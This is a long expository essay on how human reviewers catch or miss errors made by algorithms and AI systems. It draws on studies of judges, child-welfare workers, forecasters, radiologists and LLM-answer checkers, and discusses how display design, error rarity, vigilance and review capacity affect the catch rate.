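Systems that score people from records have a different weakness, because they can use only what someone has entered in a database. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl described what became the standard example. A formula uses facts such as a professor's age and academic field to calculate a 90 per cent probability that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would then disregard the prediction. The formula takes no account of broken legs because they are so rare that none occurred in the data used to create it.

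Meehl thought that such cases were real but that people would see them too often. A broken leg is a good reason to override a prediction because the fact is certain and its effect on the outcome is nearly certain. Most of what a reviewer notices is weaker evidence. If a professor is predicted to go out with 90 per cent probability, a new fact justifies overriding that prediction only if it is more than nine times as likely among professors who stay at home as among those who go out. Suppose he looked tired this morning, and this is twice as likely among those who stay at home. The chance that he goes out is still 82 per cent, so a reviewer who overrides the prediction because he looked tired will usually be wrong, even though the fact is true and relevant.

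In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl reviewed studies in which clinicians could depart from a statistical prediction. They concluded that clinicians treated too many cases as exceptions and made more wrong changes than right ones.

### Judges and the outcomes nobody sees

In many American courts, judges see a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The score is usually based on age and criminal record, while the judge can also hear the lawyers and watch the defendant. It is hard to tell whether this extra information improves decisions, because nobody learns what detained defendants would have done if released.

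Detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same age and record only if the judge noticed nothing of value beyond the record, which is the question at issue. If the judge did notice something, the detained defendants were more dangerous than their files suggest, and treating the two groups as alike would make the score look better than it is.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, addressed this problem by using the fact that courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and 14 of them reoffend, while a lenient judge releases 95 of 100 similar defendants and 20 reoffend. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, plus 25 more, then 6 of those 25 reoffend, and the strict judge would have detained 19 people who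 did not. With many judges, researchers can extrapolate to estimate what would happen if every defendant were released, and so compare each judge's overrides with the algorithm's choices.

One study of a court found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The evidence on why was only suggestive, but the better judges seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to striking events. All the judges could observe defendants in the courtroom, but they differed greatly in how well they used what they observed. In this court, letting every judge override the score would do more harm than good, and so would preventing the best judges from overriding it.

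*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Kosuke Imai, Zhichao Jiang and colleagues, 2023) dealt with the missing outcomes differently, using a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In the 1,891 cases analysed, chance determined whether the judge saw a risk assessment. Seeing the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

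Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, used the same trial to compare the judge alone, the judge with the assessment, and the assessment alone. The decision was whether to demand cash bail or to release the defendant on a signature. A needlessly harsh decision is one that demands cash from someone who would have caused no trouble anyway. Nobody can count these directly, but

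needlessly harsh decisions = all harmless defendants − harmless defendants released on a signature.

The number of harmless defendants is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups on average, so subtracting one group's total from the other's cancels it out. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the assessment, the judge releases 700, of whom 140 reoffend and 560 do not. With it, the judge releases 720, of whom 150 reoffend and 570 do not. The assessment has then led to 10 more mistaken releases and 10 fewer needlessly harsh decisions, however many defendants are harmless.

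The same subtraction cannot give an exact figure for the assessment acting alone. Some defendants it would have released had to post cash bail, so researchers don't know how they would have behaved if released without it and can calculate only a range. Ben-Michael and colleagues concluded that the assessment did not make the judge's decisions more accurate and that replacing the judge with the assessment would have made them worse.

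This result is compatible with what Angelova and colleagues found, although the two look like opposites. The studies examined different courts, tools and decisions, and a trial in a single county may happen to involve judges like the best 10 per cent. Another court can't infer from either study whether its own judges improve on the score it uses.

### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

Reviewers are more likely to catch a system's mistake when it comes from wrong inputs and they can see the correct facts. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied such a case in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016 the workers have seen a score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from county records to predict whether the authorities will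 remove the child from home within two years. They also know what the caller said and can look up the family's records.

For a time, a technical fault made some of the model's inputs wrong, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low without knowing it. The researchers later calculated the correct scores, which gave them a large set of known, unplanned errors, a rare thing in real work. They could then compare reports for which workers had seen the same score but should have seen different ones.

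Workers' decisions moved closer to the score after the county introduced it, but they were less likely to follow it when it was wrong. This held even for the highest scores, where leaving a report uninvestigated required a supervisor's approval. The workers could evidently tell wrong scores from right ones better than chance, so the study gives good reason to keep a person in that role. It doesn't show that they could find the model's mistakes when its inputs were correct, which is harder.

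*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of decisions in the same county. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9 points. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for the algorithm's limitations. Whether a smaller gap means fewer errors depends on the standard of fairness and on the children's actual risk. That risk is hard to observe because the score predicts whether the authorities will remove a child, and an investigation itself makes removal more likely.

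### Changing a sales forecast

Sales forecasts do not have this problem, because the company soon learns how much it sold, whether or not someone changed the forecast. In *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009), Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. At each company, software produced a forecast from past sales, and a planner could then raise or lower it, for example because of a coming promotion.

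In three of the four companies, the changes improved accuracy on average. The size and direction of the change made a large difference:

| Type of change | Typical effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Large | Larger average improvement |
| Small | Often made the forecast worse |
| Downward | Much more likely to help |
| Upward | Much less likely to help, and more often in the wrong direction |

A large change to a forecast usually needs a reason that the planner can explain to colleagues, such as a lost contract, which makes it similar to the broken-leg case. Small changes are more likely to be a response to random ups and downs, or to the planner's feeling that they ought to do something. Fildes and colleagues attribute the poor record of upward changes to optimism.

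Optimism can spoil a forecast even when the planner is right that sales will rise. If the software's forecast is too low by e units and the planner raises it by a units, the squared error changes from e² to (e − a)², so the improvement is

e² − (e − a)² = a(2e − a).

Adjusting a forecast reduces its error only if the actual effect is more than half the size of the adjustment. A planner who adds 40 units for a promotion that brings in 15 has the right information and adjusts in the right direction, but increases the error from 15 units to 25. Adding 20 would have reduced it to 5.

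This arithmetic is one reason to discount a reviewer's correction instead of accepting or rejecting it whole. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch (1990) found that a plain average of a model's forecast and a manager's was more accurate than either. When the manager is exactly right, however, averaging removes only half of the model's error. An organisation that keeps records can do better by estimating separate discounts for upward and downward changes.

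Later evidence is less favourable to planners. Fildes, Goodwin and Shari De Baets (2025), in *Forecast Value Added in Demand Planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Manual changes improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward changes were again more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward ones usually improved it, particularly if they were large. The researchers found little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. Planners seemed instead to respond to cues that were of little or no use for predicting sales. A statistical correction for their usual biases made the adjusted forecasts more accurate.

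## Designing the display so that errors can be seen

Any reviewer may react to useless cues, as the sales planners did, if the useful evidence is hard to see. Gaube and colleagues argue that catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, as well as on the reviewer's ability and the means of intervening. A better display can raise a reviewer's sensitivity (d′) by making wrong judgments easier to tell from correct ones, while other changes only move the criterion.

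### Which displays people read well

For *Graphical Perception* (1984), the statisticians William Cleveland and Robert McGill showed people charts with two marked quantities and asked what percentage the smaller was of the larger. People were most accurate when they compared positions along a common scale, as in a bar chart where every bar starts from the same line. Their errors were 1.4 to 2.5 times as large when they compared lengths that started at different heights, as in a stacked bar chart, and about twice as large when they compared angles in a pie chart. Drawing also on theory and earlier research, Cleveland and McGill ranked area below length and angle, and put shading and colour intensity last.

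Inaccurate reading lowers d′ directly. If a fault changes a quantity by a certain amount, and inaccurate reading is all that hides the change, then

d′ = change caused by the fault / standard deviation of people's readings.

A chart that halves the spread of readings doubles d′. This helps only if the chart shows the quantity that the fault changes. Often each quantity looks normal on its own, and the fault lies in how they relate to each other.

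Christopher Wickens and Melody Carswell (1995), in *The Proximity Compatibility Principle*, advise designers to put information together if people have to combine it. Someone checking the total on an invoice, for example, should see it next to the sum of the items. Besides placing values side by side, a designer can give them the same colour, connect them with lines or merge them into one shape. When people need only one value, such as an invoice number they have to copy, the designer should keep it separate, because nearby values can distract them.

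*Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) proposed drawing the constraints of a complex system, such as a power station, on the operator's screen, so that a violation shows as a broken pattern. Designers can't prepare operators for a fault that nobody foresaw, but such a fault usually still breaks a known constraint, such as the conservation of mass. In *Inducing Effective Operator Control through Ecological Interface Design*, Pawlak and Vicente (1996) had people spend about an hour each weekday for a month running a simulated plant that pumps and heats water. During normal operation, people did equally well with this kind of display and with a conventional one. When something broke, those whose display showed the constraints detected the fault faster and diagnosed it more accurately.

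### A tank that loses water

Suppose a tank's instruments give these readings, all in litres per minute:

| Inflow | Outflow | Rise in the tank's contents |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 1 |

None of the three numbers is alarming. To find the fault, a reviewer has to remember that the contents should rise by the inflow minus the outflow, subtract 5 from 8, and notice that the contents are rising by 1 instead of 3. The same readings can go into one figure:

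```
Water in              ████████
Water out + stored    █████▒
```

The dark part of the lower bar is the outflow and the light part is the water that stayed in the tank. All the water that comes in must leave or stay, so the two bars should end at the same point. The lower bar ends two units short, so two litres a minute are missing. The reviewer only has to compare two positions on a common scale.

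Suppose that normal variation in the flows gives the rise a standard deviation of 2 litres per minute, and that the mismatch between the bars varies only because of meter error, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A leak of 2 litres per minute shifts both by 2. A reviewer who watches only the rise has a d′ of 2/2 = 1, while one who sees the mismatch has a d′ of 2/0.5 = 4. With a criterion midway between the peaks, seeing the mismatch raises the catch rate from 69 to 98 per cent and lowers the false-override rate from 31 to 2 per cent.

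A reviewer who always did the subtraction correctly would also reach a d′ of 4 from the three numbers. The figure adds no information, but it removes a calculation that a busy person is likely to skip. Printing the rise in red whenever it falls below 2 might make the reviewer object more often, but it would not make a low rise any better a sign of a leak.

The figure also has limits. It doesn't show whether a problem is a leak or a faulty meter. If both flow meters read two litres too high, the errors cancel out and the bars line up. They would also line up if the tank were filling with the wrong liquid.

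### Alarms that show how likely an error is

Software that can draw the gap between the bars can also measure it and sound an alarm. An on/off alarm set at one litre per minute sounds the same for a gap of 1.1, which may be a meter error, as for a gap of 6. *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, by Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz (1988), reports tests of alarms that also indicated how likely a real problem was. Participants monitored four numbers for a signal while keeping up a tracking task, and an automatic monitor used colours or synthetic speech to indicate how likely a signal was. The researchers concluded that such alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks and need not add to their workload.

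In principle, graded evidence can also raise sensitivity slightly, as in the earlier calculation for two judges. But Bartlett and McCarley's participants gained nothing from seeing how strong the aid's evidence was. They had only one task, so they never had to decide when to look.

Graded alarms may help mainly by directing attention. Suppose an alarm marks 100 cases, 40 of which are errors, and the reviewer has time to check 30. A reviewer who picks at random will find 12 errors on average. If the alarm labels 30 of the cases "likely errors" and 24 of them are, a reviewer who checks those 30 can find 24 errors without being any better at judging a case.

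### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

AI systems often present an explanation with their output. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps a reviewer spot mistakes only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Suppose an AI answers that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, the reviewer has to solve the maze to check the answer. If the AI also draws its path, the reviewer only has to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

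Most explanations in AI research list or highlight the features that influenced the output, which does not necessarily show that the output is right. Fok and Weld give two examples that look alike on the screen. In the first, an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that states this, so a reader can confirm the answer. In the second, an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The review ends by calling the film terrible, so the highlights make a wrong answer look well founded.

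Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. It did in five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did as well when they saw the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation. This could be why explanations made no difference on average in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. However, Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves when the results were already public, so the pattern still needs to be tested in experiments that vary how much effort it takes to check the AI's answer.

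In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran maze experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named the correct one 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, its path went through a wall. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted, or one minus the catch rate.

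| What the researchers changed | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|
| Drew the AI's path on small or medium mazes | No clear change |
| Drew the path on large mazes (50 by 50 squares) | Fell |
| Wrote the path as a list ("left, up, right…") | No better than giving no explanation |
| Coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall | Fell to zero |
| Paid 50 cents for each correct answer instead of 1 cent | Fell |

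Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. If the AI is wrong in one maze out of five, a check that always finds the right exit earns 10 cents on average at the higher rate of pay and 0.2 cents at the lower one. A drawn path saves a lot of work on a large maze but hardly any on a small one, which people can solve at a glance.

In the large mazes, people's overall accuracy also rose, which suggests that the drawn path helped them tell right answers from wrong ones and did not just make them reject more. The result for blue paths comes from only 15 people. It also has limited practical use, because software that can detect where a path crosses a wall could reject the path without human review.

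### Sources and written explanations

More recent experiments have tested adding explanations and source links to chatbot answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of AI answers that came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people checked answers that an AI system had extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. About 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search method rated most relevant, and a third saw an explanation from a language model. The researchers told the third group that a different AI would check the answer, but they had instructed the model to justify it.

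The table converts both studies' average results into the measures used here. A higher c means people needed more evidence before rejecting an answer.

| Study | What people saw with the answer | Catch rate | False-override rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 22% | 33% | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| | Explanation | 17% | 22% | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| | Sources | 32% | 27% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
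| | Explanation and sources | 23% | 20% | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Irons and colleagues | Full article | 74% | 9% | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| | Three paragraphs | 81% | 16% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| | AI explanation | 40% | 2% | 1.8 | 1.2 |

In both studies, explanations mainly made people accept more answers, right and wrong (a shift in criterion), and hardly changed how well they told the two apart. Sources raised d′ by about 0.5 in the first study without making people more inclined to agree, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. The d′ values in that study are close to zero, and some are negative, because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.

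Reviewers caught 40 per cent of errors with the explanation and 74 per cent with the full article. But if the rates from the second study carried over to a system that is wrong 2 per cent of the time, the error rate after review would be about 3 per cent with the explanation and 9 per cent with the full article, both worse than leaving the answers alone. The explanation also cut the time per correct judgment from 46 to 25 seconds. Its disadvantage was clearest for answers that summarised or listed several points, which people judged less accurately with the explanation than with the full article.

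If explanations fail because they add no evidence, better wording should not help. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics and factual questions in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. They sorted answers into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether a rater had judged it correctly without the explanation, then averaged the accuracy of judgements made with the explanation across the groups. Accepting every answer therefore scores only 50 per cent. The score improved when the explanation included conflicts with the model's other attempts at the same problem or results from an outside fact-check, but not when the explanation was restyled or given well-calibrated statements of confidence.

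The raters in these tests were AI models, so people might respond differently. In a small comparison by Zhu and colleagues, 19 students judged mathematics answers correctly 84 per cent of the time when they could not see the model's reasoning and 81 per cent when they could.

### Highlights and uncertainty marks

Highlights can help people find the relevant part of a text faster, but they can also make an answer look as if someone has already checked it. *HoT* (2025) describes a method in which a language model highlights the facts it uses from a question and where they appear in its reasoning. In a test, 63 students judged whether the model's answers were right, with or without the highlights.

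*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways to show how unsure a model is: a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, and red shading on individual words. The 192 participants, who did not have medical jobs, were given eight hard medical questions with AI answers that were wrong half the time.

| Study | Marks on the answer | Catch rate | False-override rate | d′ | c |
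|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HoT* | None | 72% | 21% | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| | Highlighted facts | 55% | 16% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | None | 53% | 18% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| | Uncertain words | 42% | 12% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| | Score for each step | 49% | 18% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| | Score for whole answer | 44% | 23% | 0.6 | 0.4 |

With highlighted facts, students took 47 seconds per answer instead of 62 but missed more errors. *HoT* argues that highlights would still improve accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. On these figures, however, highlighted review is the most accurate option only if the model is wrong about 22 to 25 per cent of the time. Below that range, accepting every answer is more accurate, and above it, reviewing plain text is.

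Marking uncertain words made people agree with the AI significantly more often, but d′ stayed at 1.0. None of the marks significantly changed accuracy, so the low d′ for the whole-answer score may be due to chance. People who saw scores for each step searched the web on about 25 per cent of questions, compared with 34 per cent for people who saw no marks, so they less often consulted evidence from outside the AI's answer.

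*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking uncertain passages, warns that readers may take the unmarked text as verified. Methods that look for inconsistency between a model's answers are weakest when the model repeats the same false claim every time. Its uncertainty then appears low, so the claim stays unmarked and readers may take it as verified.

Colour can be more useful when it helps people make a specific comparison. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 students checked solutions to school mathematics problems. One group saw plain text. The other groups saw the problem next to the solution, with each quantity in the same colour on both sides, and the solution as separate steps, lines of code or a diagram. This follows the advice to put the things people have to compare next to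 each other.

| Format | Judged correctly | Found the wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Separate steps | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Lines of code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The first column is weak evidence because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected every solution would have scored 90 per cent, more than any group did. The second column is more convincing because being more suspicious does not help a student find the step with the error. The formats differed from plain text in several ways, so we cannot tell from this study how much the colours or the layout contributed.

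### From an error to a display

These results suggest a procedure for designing a review screen:

1. **Name the error.** "Anything that looks wrong" gives the reviewer nothing specific to compare. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave people 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred looking for particular mistakes, such as points that a student had not earned, with the AI's known weaknesses in mind.
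2. **Find the relation that the error breaks.** In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, one wrong answer stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The explanation then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. If the answer were right, Brazil would need more than 287 million people. Some errors, such as misjudging the tone of a film review, break no relation this simple, and the reviewer then needs the original text or other evidence.
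3. **Display that relation.** A bar for Brazil's 213 million could end well short of a line at 287 million. Participants had to find the numbers in a paragraph and do the division themselves. They accepted 70 per cent of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted them, compared with 83 per cent of those with consistent explanations. The contradictions helped, but most people still missed them or ignored them.
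4. **Measure the catch rate, along with the false-override rate.** Reviewers should judge a mixture of right and wrong outputs with the old display and the new one, to show whether d′ rises or only c changes. Showing a rise in the catch rate from 60 to 80 per cent takes about 80 wrong outputs per display for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result, assuming independent judgments.

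The test should include errors that the new display cannot reveal. If the AI had given South America's population as 300 million, Brazil's bar would have passed the two-thirds line, and a reviewer who trusted the picture might have been less likely to check the number.

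## Choosing what to review, how much and in what order

The share of errors that reviewers catch depends on the design of the display, but also on how rare errors are, how long the reviewers have been working and whether they see the system's answer before forming their own. Reviewers can catch errors only in the cases they receive.

### Why people miss rare errors

*Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, reports an experiment in which people did an artificial baggage-screening task. They missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the bags contained one, 16 per cent when one bag in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. If reviewers behave the same way, they will catch a smaller share of an AI system's errors as the system improves and its errors become rarer.

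Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one (g = 1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other things hardly differed (g = 0.13, not significant). Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the 1.80 estimate may be too high.

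The results for 141 people in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* show the same pattern. The last two columns are calculated here from the average rates:

| Searches with a target | Targets found | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 2% | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 40% | 0.4% | 2.4 | 1.4 |

Demanding more evidence when errors are rare is harmful if a missed error is much worse than a false override, as in cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this in a hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, keeping the share of cases with cancer at about 1 per cent. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a session of about three hours, where half the cases had cancer.

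| | Normal work | Test session |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women flagged | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| c | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The radiologists' criterion shifted in the expected direction. Their sensitivity also looks lower in normal work, but with only 50 cancers this could be chance. The two settings differed in other ways too, although radiologists would presumably try harder when they believed the patients were real.

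A particular kind of error can be rare even if errors in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items in baggage. Players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. A reviewer with a good overall catch rate may still miss most of the unusual errors.

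### Correcting the shift

Some misses happen because people respond too quickly. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that letting them correct their responses readily reduced misses. An undo button is easy to try, but it does not always solve the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier tests of seven remedies, in which only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. The bursts also increased false alarms, as one would expect if they shifted people's criterion for reporting a target.

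Feedback can make the problem worse if it reflects how often targets actually occur. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that told people after every search whether they had been right. Many reviewers get no such feedback at work, so laboratory studies may overstate how much these reviewers shift.

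In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), 290 people on a commercial platform judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. A third of the images had known answers and came with feedback. Either 20 or 50 per cent of these showed cancerous cells, while the share among the other images was always 20 per cent. The 50 per cent mix reduced misses on the other images but increased false alarms.

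An organisation can also leave reviewers' criterion alone and correct for it afterwards. Epping and colleagues asked some participants for a probability p instead of a yes or no, then used the images with known answers to fit a correction:

log odds after correction = α × log odds of p + β.

A positive β raises every probability. With α = 1 and β = 1.39, a stated 30 per cent becomes 63 per cent, which changes the more likely answer from no to yes. When feedback followed the true frequencies, a majority vote of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28 per cent of cancerous cells. Averaging nine probabilities, with corrections for each person and for the group, cut the misses to about 9 per cent, with false alarms at about 3 per cent. The method needs enough cases with known answers to estimate α and β, and reviewers who give probabilities rather than verdicts.

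### Long watches and reliable systems

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more and more signs of submarines as their watches went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem with a simulated radar display, the Clock Test. The review chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first 30 minutes and then more slowly over the rest of the two hours. In later studies of many such tasks, the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

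Researchers still disagree about the cause. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), which reviews 75 years of this research, finds that people often become more reluctant to report signals, perhaps because they expect too many at first and gradually learn how rare they are. In some studies, sensitivity also seems to fall. But a person who stops watching for a while reports neither real signals nor false ones, which can look like a loss of sensitivity in the data.

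The remedies are less controversial. In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break, a telephone interruption or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention did nothing. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced it. These findings apply best to live monitoring, where people can't go back to a signal they missed. Someone reviewing a file can look again, so the 30-minute limit doesn't suit every review shift. An organisation can find its own limit by comparing catch rates early and late in a shift.

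A system that rarely fails creates a different problem, complacency, in which people monitor it less closely than they should. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments on complacency in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that it occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 40 people flew a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. They were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

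Reviewers should have time set aside for checking, instead of having to check while answering calls or doing other work. Nobody should make a good system worse just to keep reviewers alert.

### Judging before or after seeing the answer

A reviewer who sees the system's answer before deciding may anchor on it, meaning their own judgment stays too close to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) in which people decided pretrial cases with or without a risk score. Participants anchored on the score, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions. The same book reports that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. Neither experiment tested whether the system's output would have influenced people less if they had made their own decision first.

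Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this more directly in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 participants. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions than people who were shown the suggestion with an explanation. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, so at work they may help less with the reviewers who most need them.

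Deciding first also takes time. Suppose that judging a case from scratch takes three minutes and catches 75 per cent of errors, while checking a displayed answer takes one minute and catches 40 per cent. The system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, and the reviewer has 300 minutes:

| | Cases reviewed | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Long queue, judge first | 100 | 3.75 |
| Long queue, see the answer first | 300 | 6 |
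| Only 100 cases, judge first | 100 | 3.75 |
| Only 100 cases, see the answer first | 100 | 2 |

Judging first is therefore better when reviewers have time for every case that needs review. When the queue is too long for that, judging first is better only if it increases the catch rate by a larger factor than it increases the time per case.

Committing to an answer first also doesn't help people combine two opinions well. People who already give a good aid too little weight, like Bartlett and McCarley's participants, could become even less willing to defer to it after committing to their own opinion. The diagnosis study by Zöller and colleagues avoided this problem because software combined the independent answers. If a reviewer must make the final decision, committing first is most promising where people accept too many wrong answers. It also leaves a record of what the reviewer thought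 unaided, which an auditor needs to find out whether the reviewer knows something the system doesn't.

### How much to review

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, describes the limit on review with a simple condition:

number of cases × time needed per case ≤ reviewers' available time.

When reviewing every case properly would take more time than reviewers have, they must either skip cases or spend less time on each. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where some promotions reduce the hours an examiner has for each application. Examiners then search less and grant more patents, and on average these are less likely to be valid. An organisation may not notice a similar decline in its own review, because it sees only the errors that reviewers catch.

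Hiring may not solve the problem for long. If the work grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the available review time postpones overload by about 2.6 years (ln 2/ln 1.3). Naito's argument is theoretical and applies where outsiders can submit as much as they like. A hospital with a stable number of patients may well be able to hire enough reviewers.

Take 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer with time for 100 proper reviews. As in the earlier calculations, the reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors they see and wrongly overrides 5 per cent of correct judgments. If the software can rank cases by how likely they are to be wrong, and the first 100 contain 30 of the errors, the options compare as follows:

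| Cases reviewed | Errors among them | Errors caught | Correct judgments spoiled | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 100 at random | 5 | 3 | 4.8 | 51.8 |
| 100 ranked most likely to be wrong | 30 | 18 | 3.5 | 35.5 |
| All 1,000 (ten times the work) | 50 | 30 | 47.5 | 67.5 |

Ranking catches six times as many errors as random selection for the same work. Reviewing only the top 100 also leaves fewer wrong judgments than reviewing everything, even if the reviewer has unlimited time. This reviewer corrects as many judgments as they spoil when about 7.7 per cent are wrong. The error rate is 30 per cent in the top 100 but only 2.2 per cent in the other 900. Reviewing those 900 would catch 12 errors and spoil 44 correct judgments, so it is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least 3.7 times as bad as a false override.

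The reviewer could instead look briefly at all 1,000 cases, spending a tenth of the time a proper review takes on each. To catch 18 errors this way, they would have to spot 36 per cent of the 50 errors while leaving the 950 correct judgments unchanged.

If some errors do more harm than others, the ranking should use the probability of an error multiplied by its cost. A case with a 5 per cent chance of a €10,000 mistake (an expected loss of €500) should come before one with a 50 per cent chance of a €200 mistake (€100).

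How much a ranking helps depends on how well the system's uncertainty matches its mistakes, and accuracy does not measure that match. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. A buyer who compared only their accuracy would have missed the difference in staffing costs.

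### Confident mistakes and the random share

The ranking in the example leaves 20 errors outside the first 100, and no reviewer will see them. If the ranking uses the system's confidence, these are the errors the system made with high confidence. For instance, a document system might read the wrong line on every form with a new layout and still report high confidence each time.

This kind of fault can grow unnoticed. Suppose the new layout becomes common and adds 45 confident errors per 1,000 decisions. The reviewer still finds 18 errors in the top 100, so the review records look the same as before, even though the number of errors has almost doubled.

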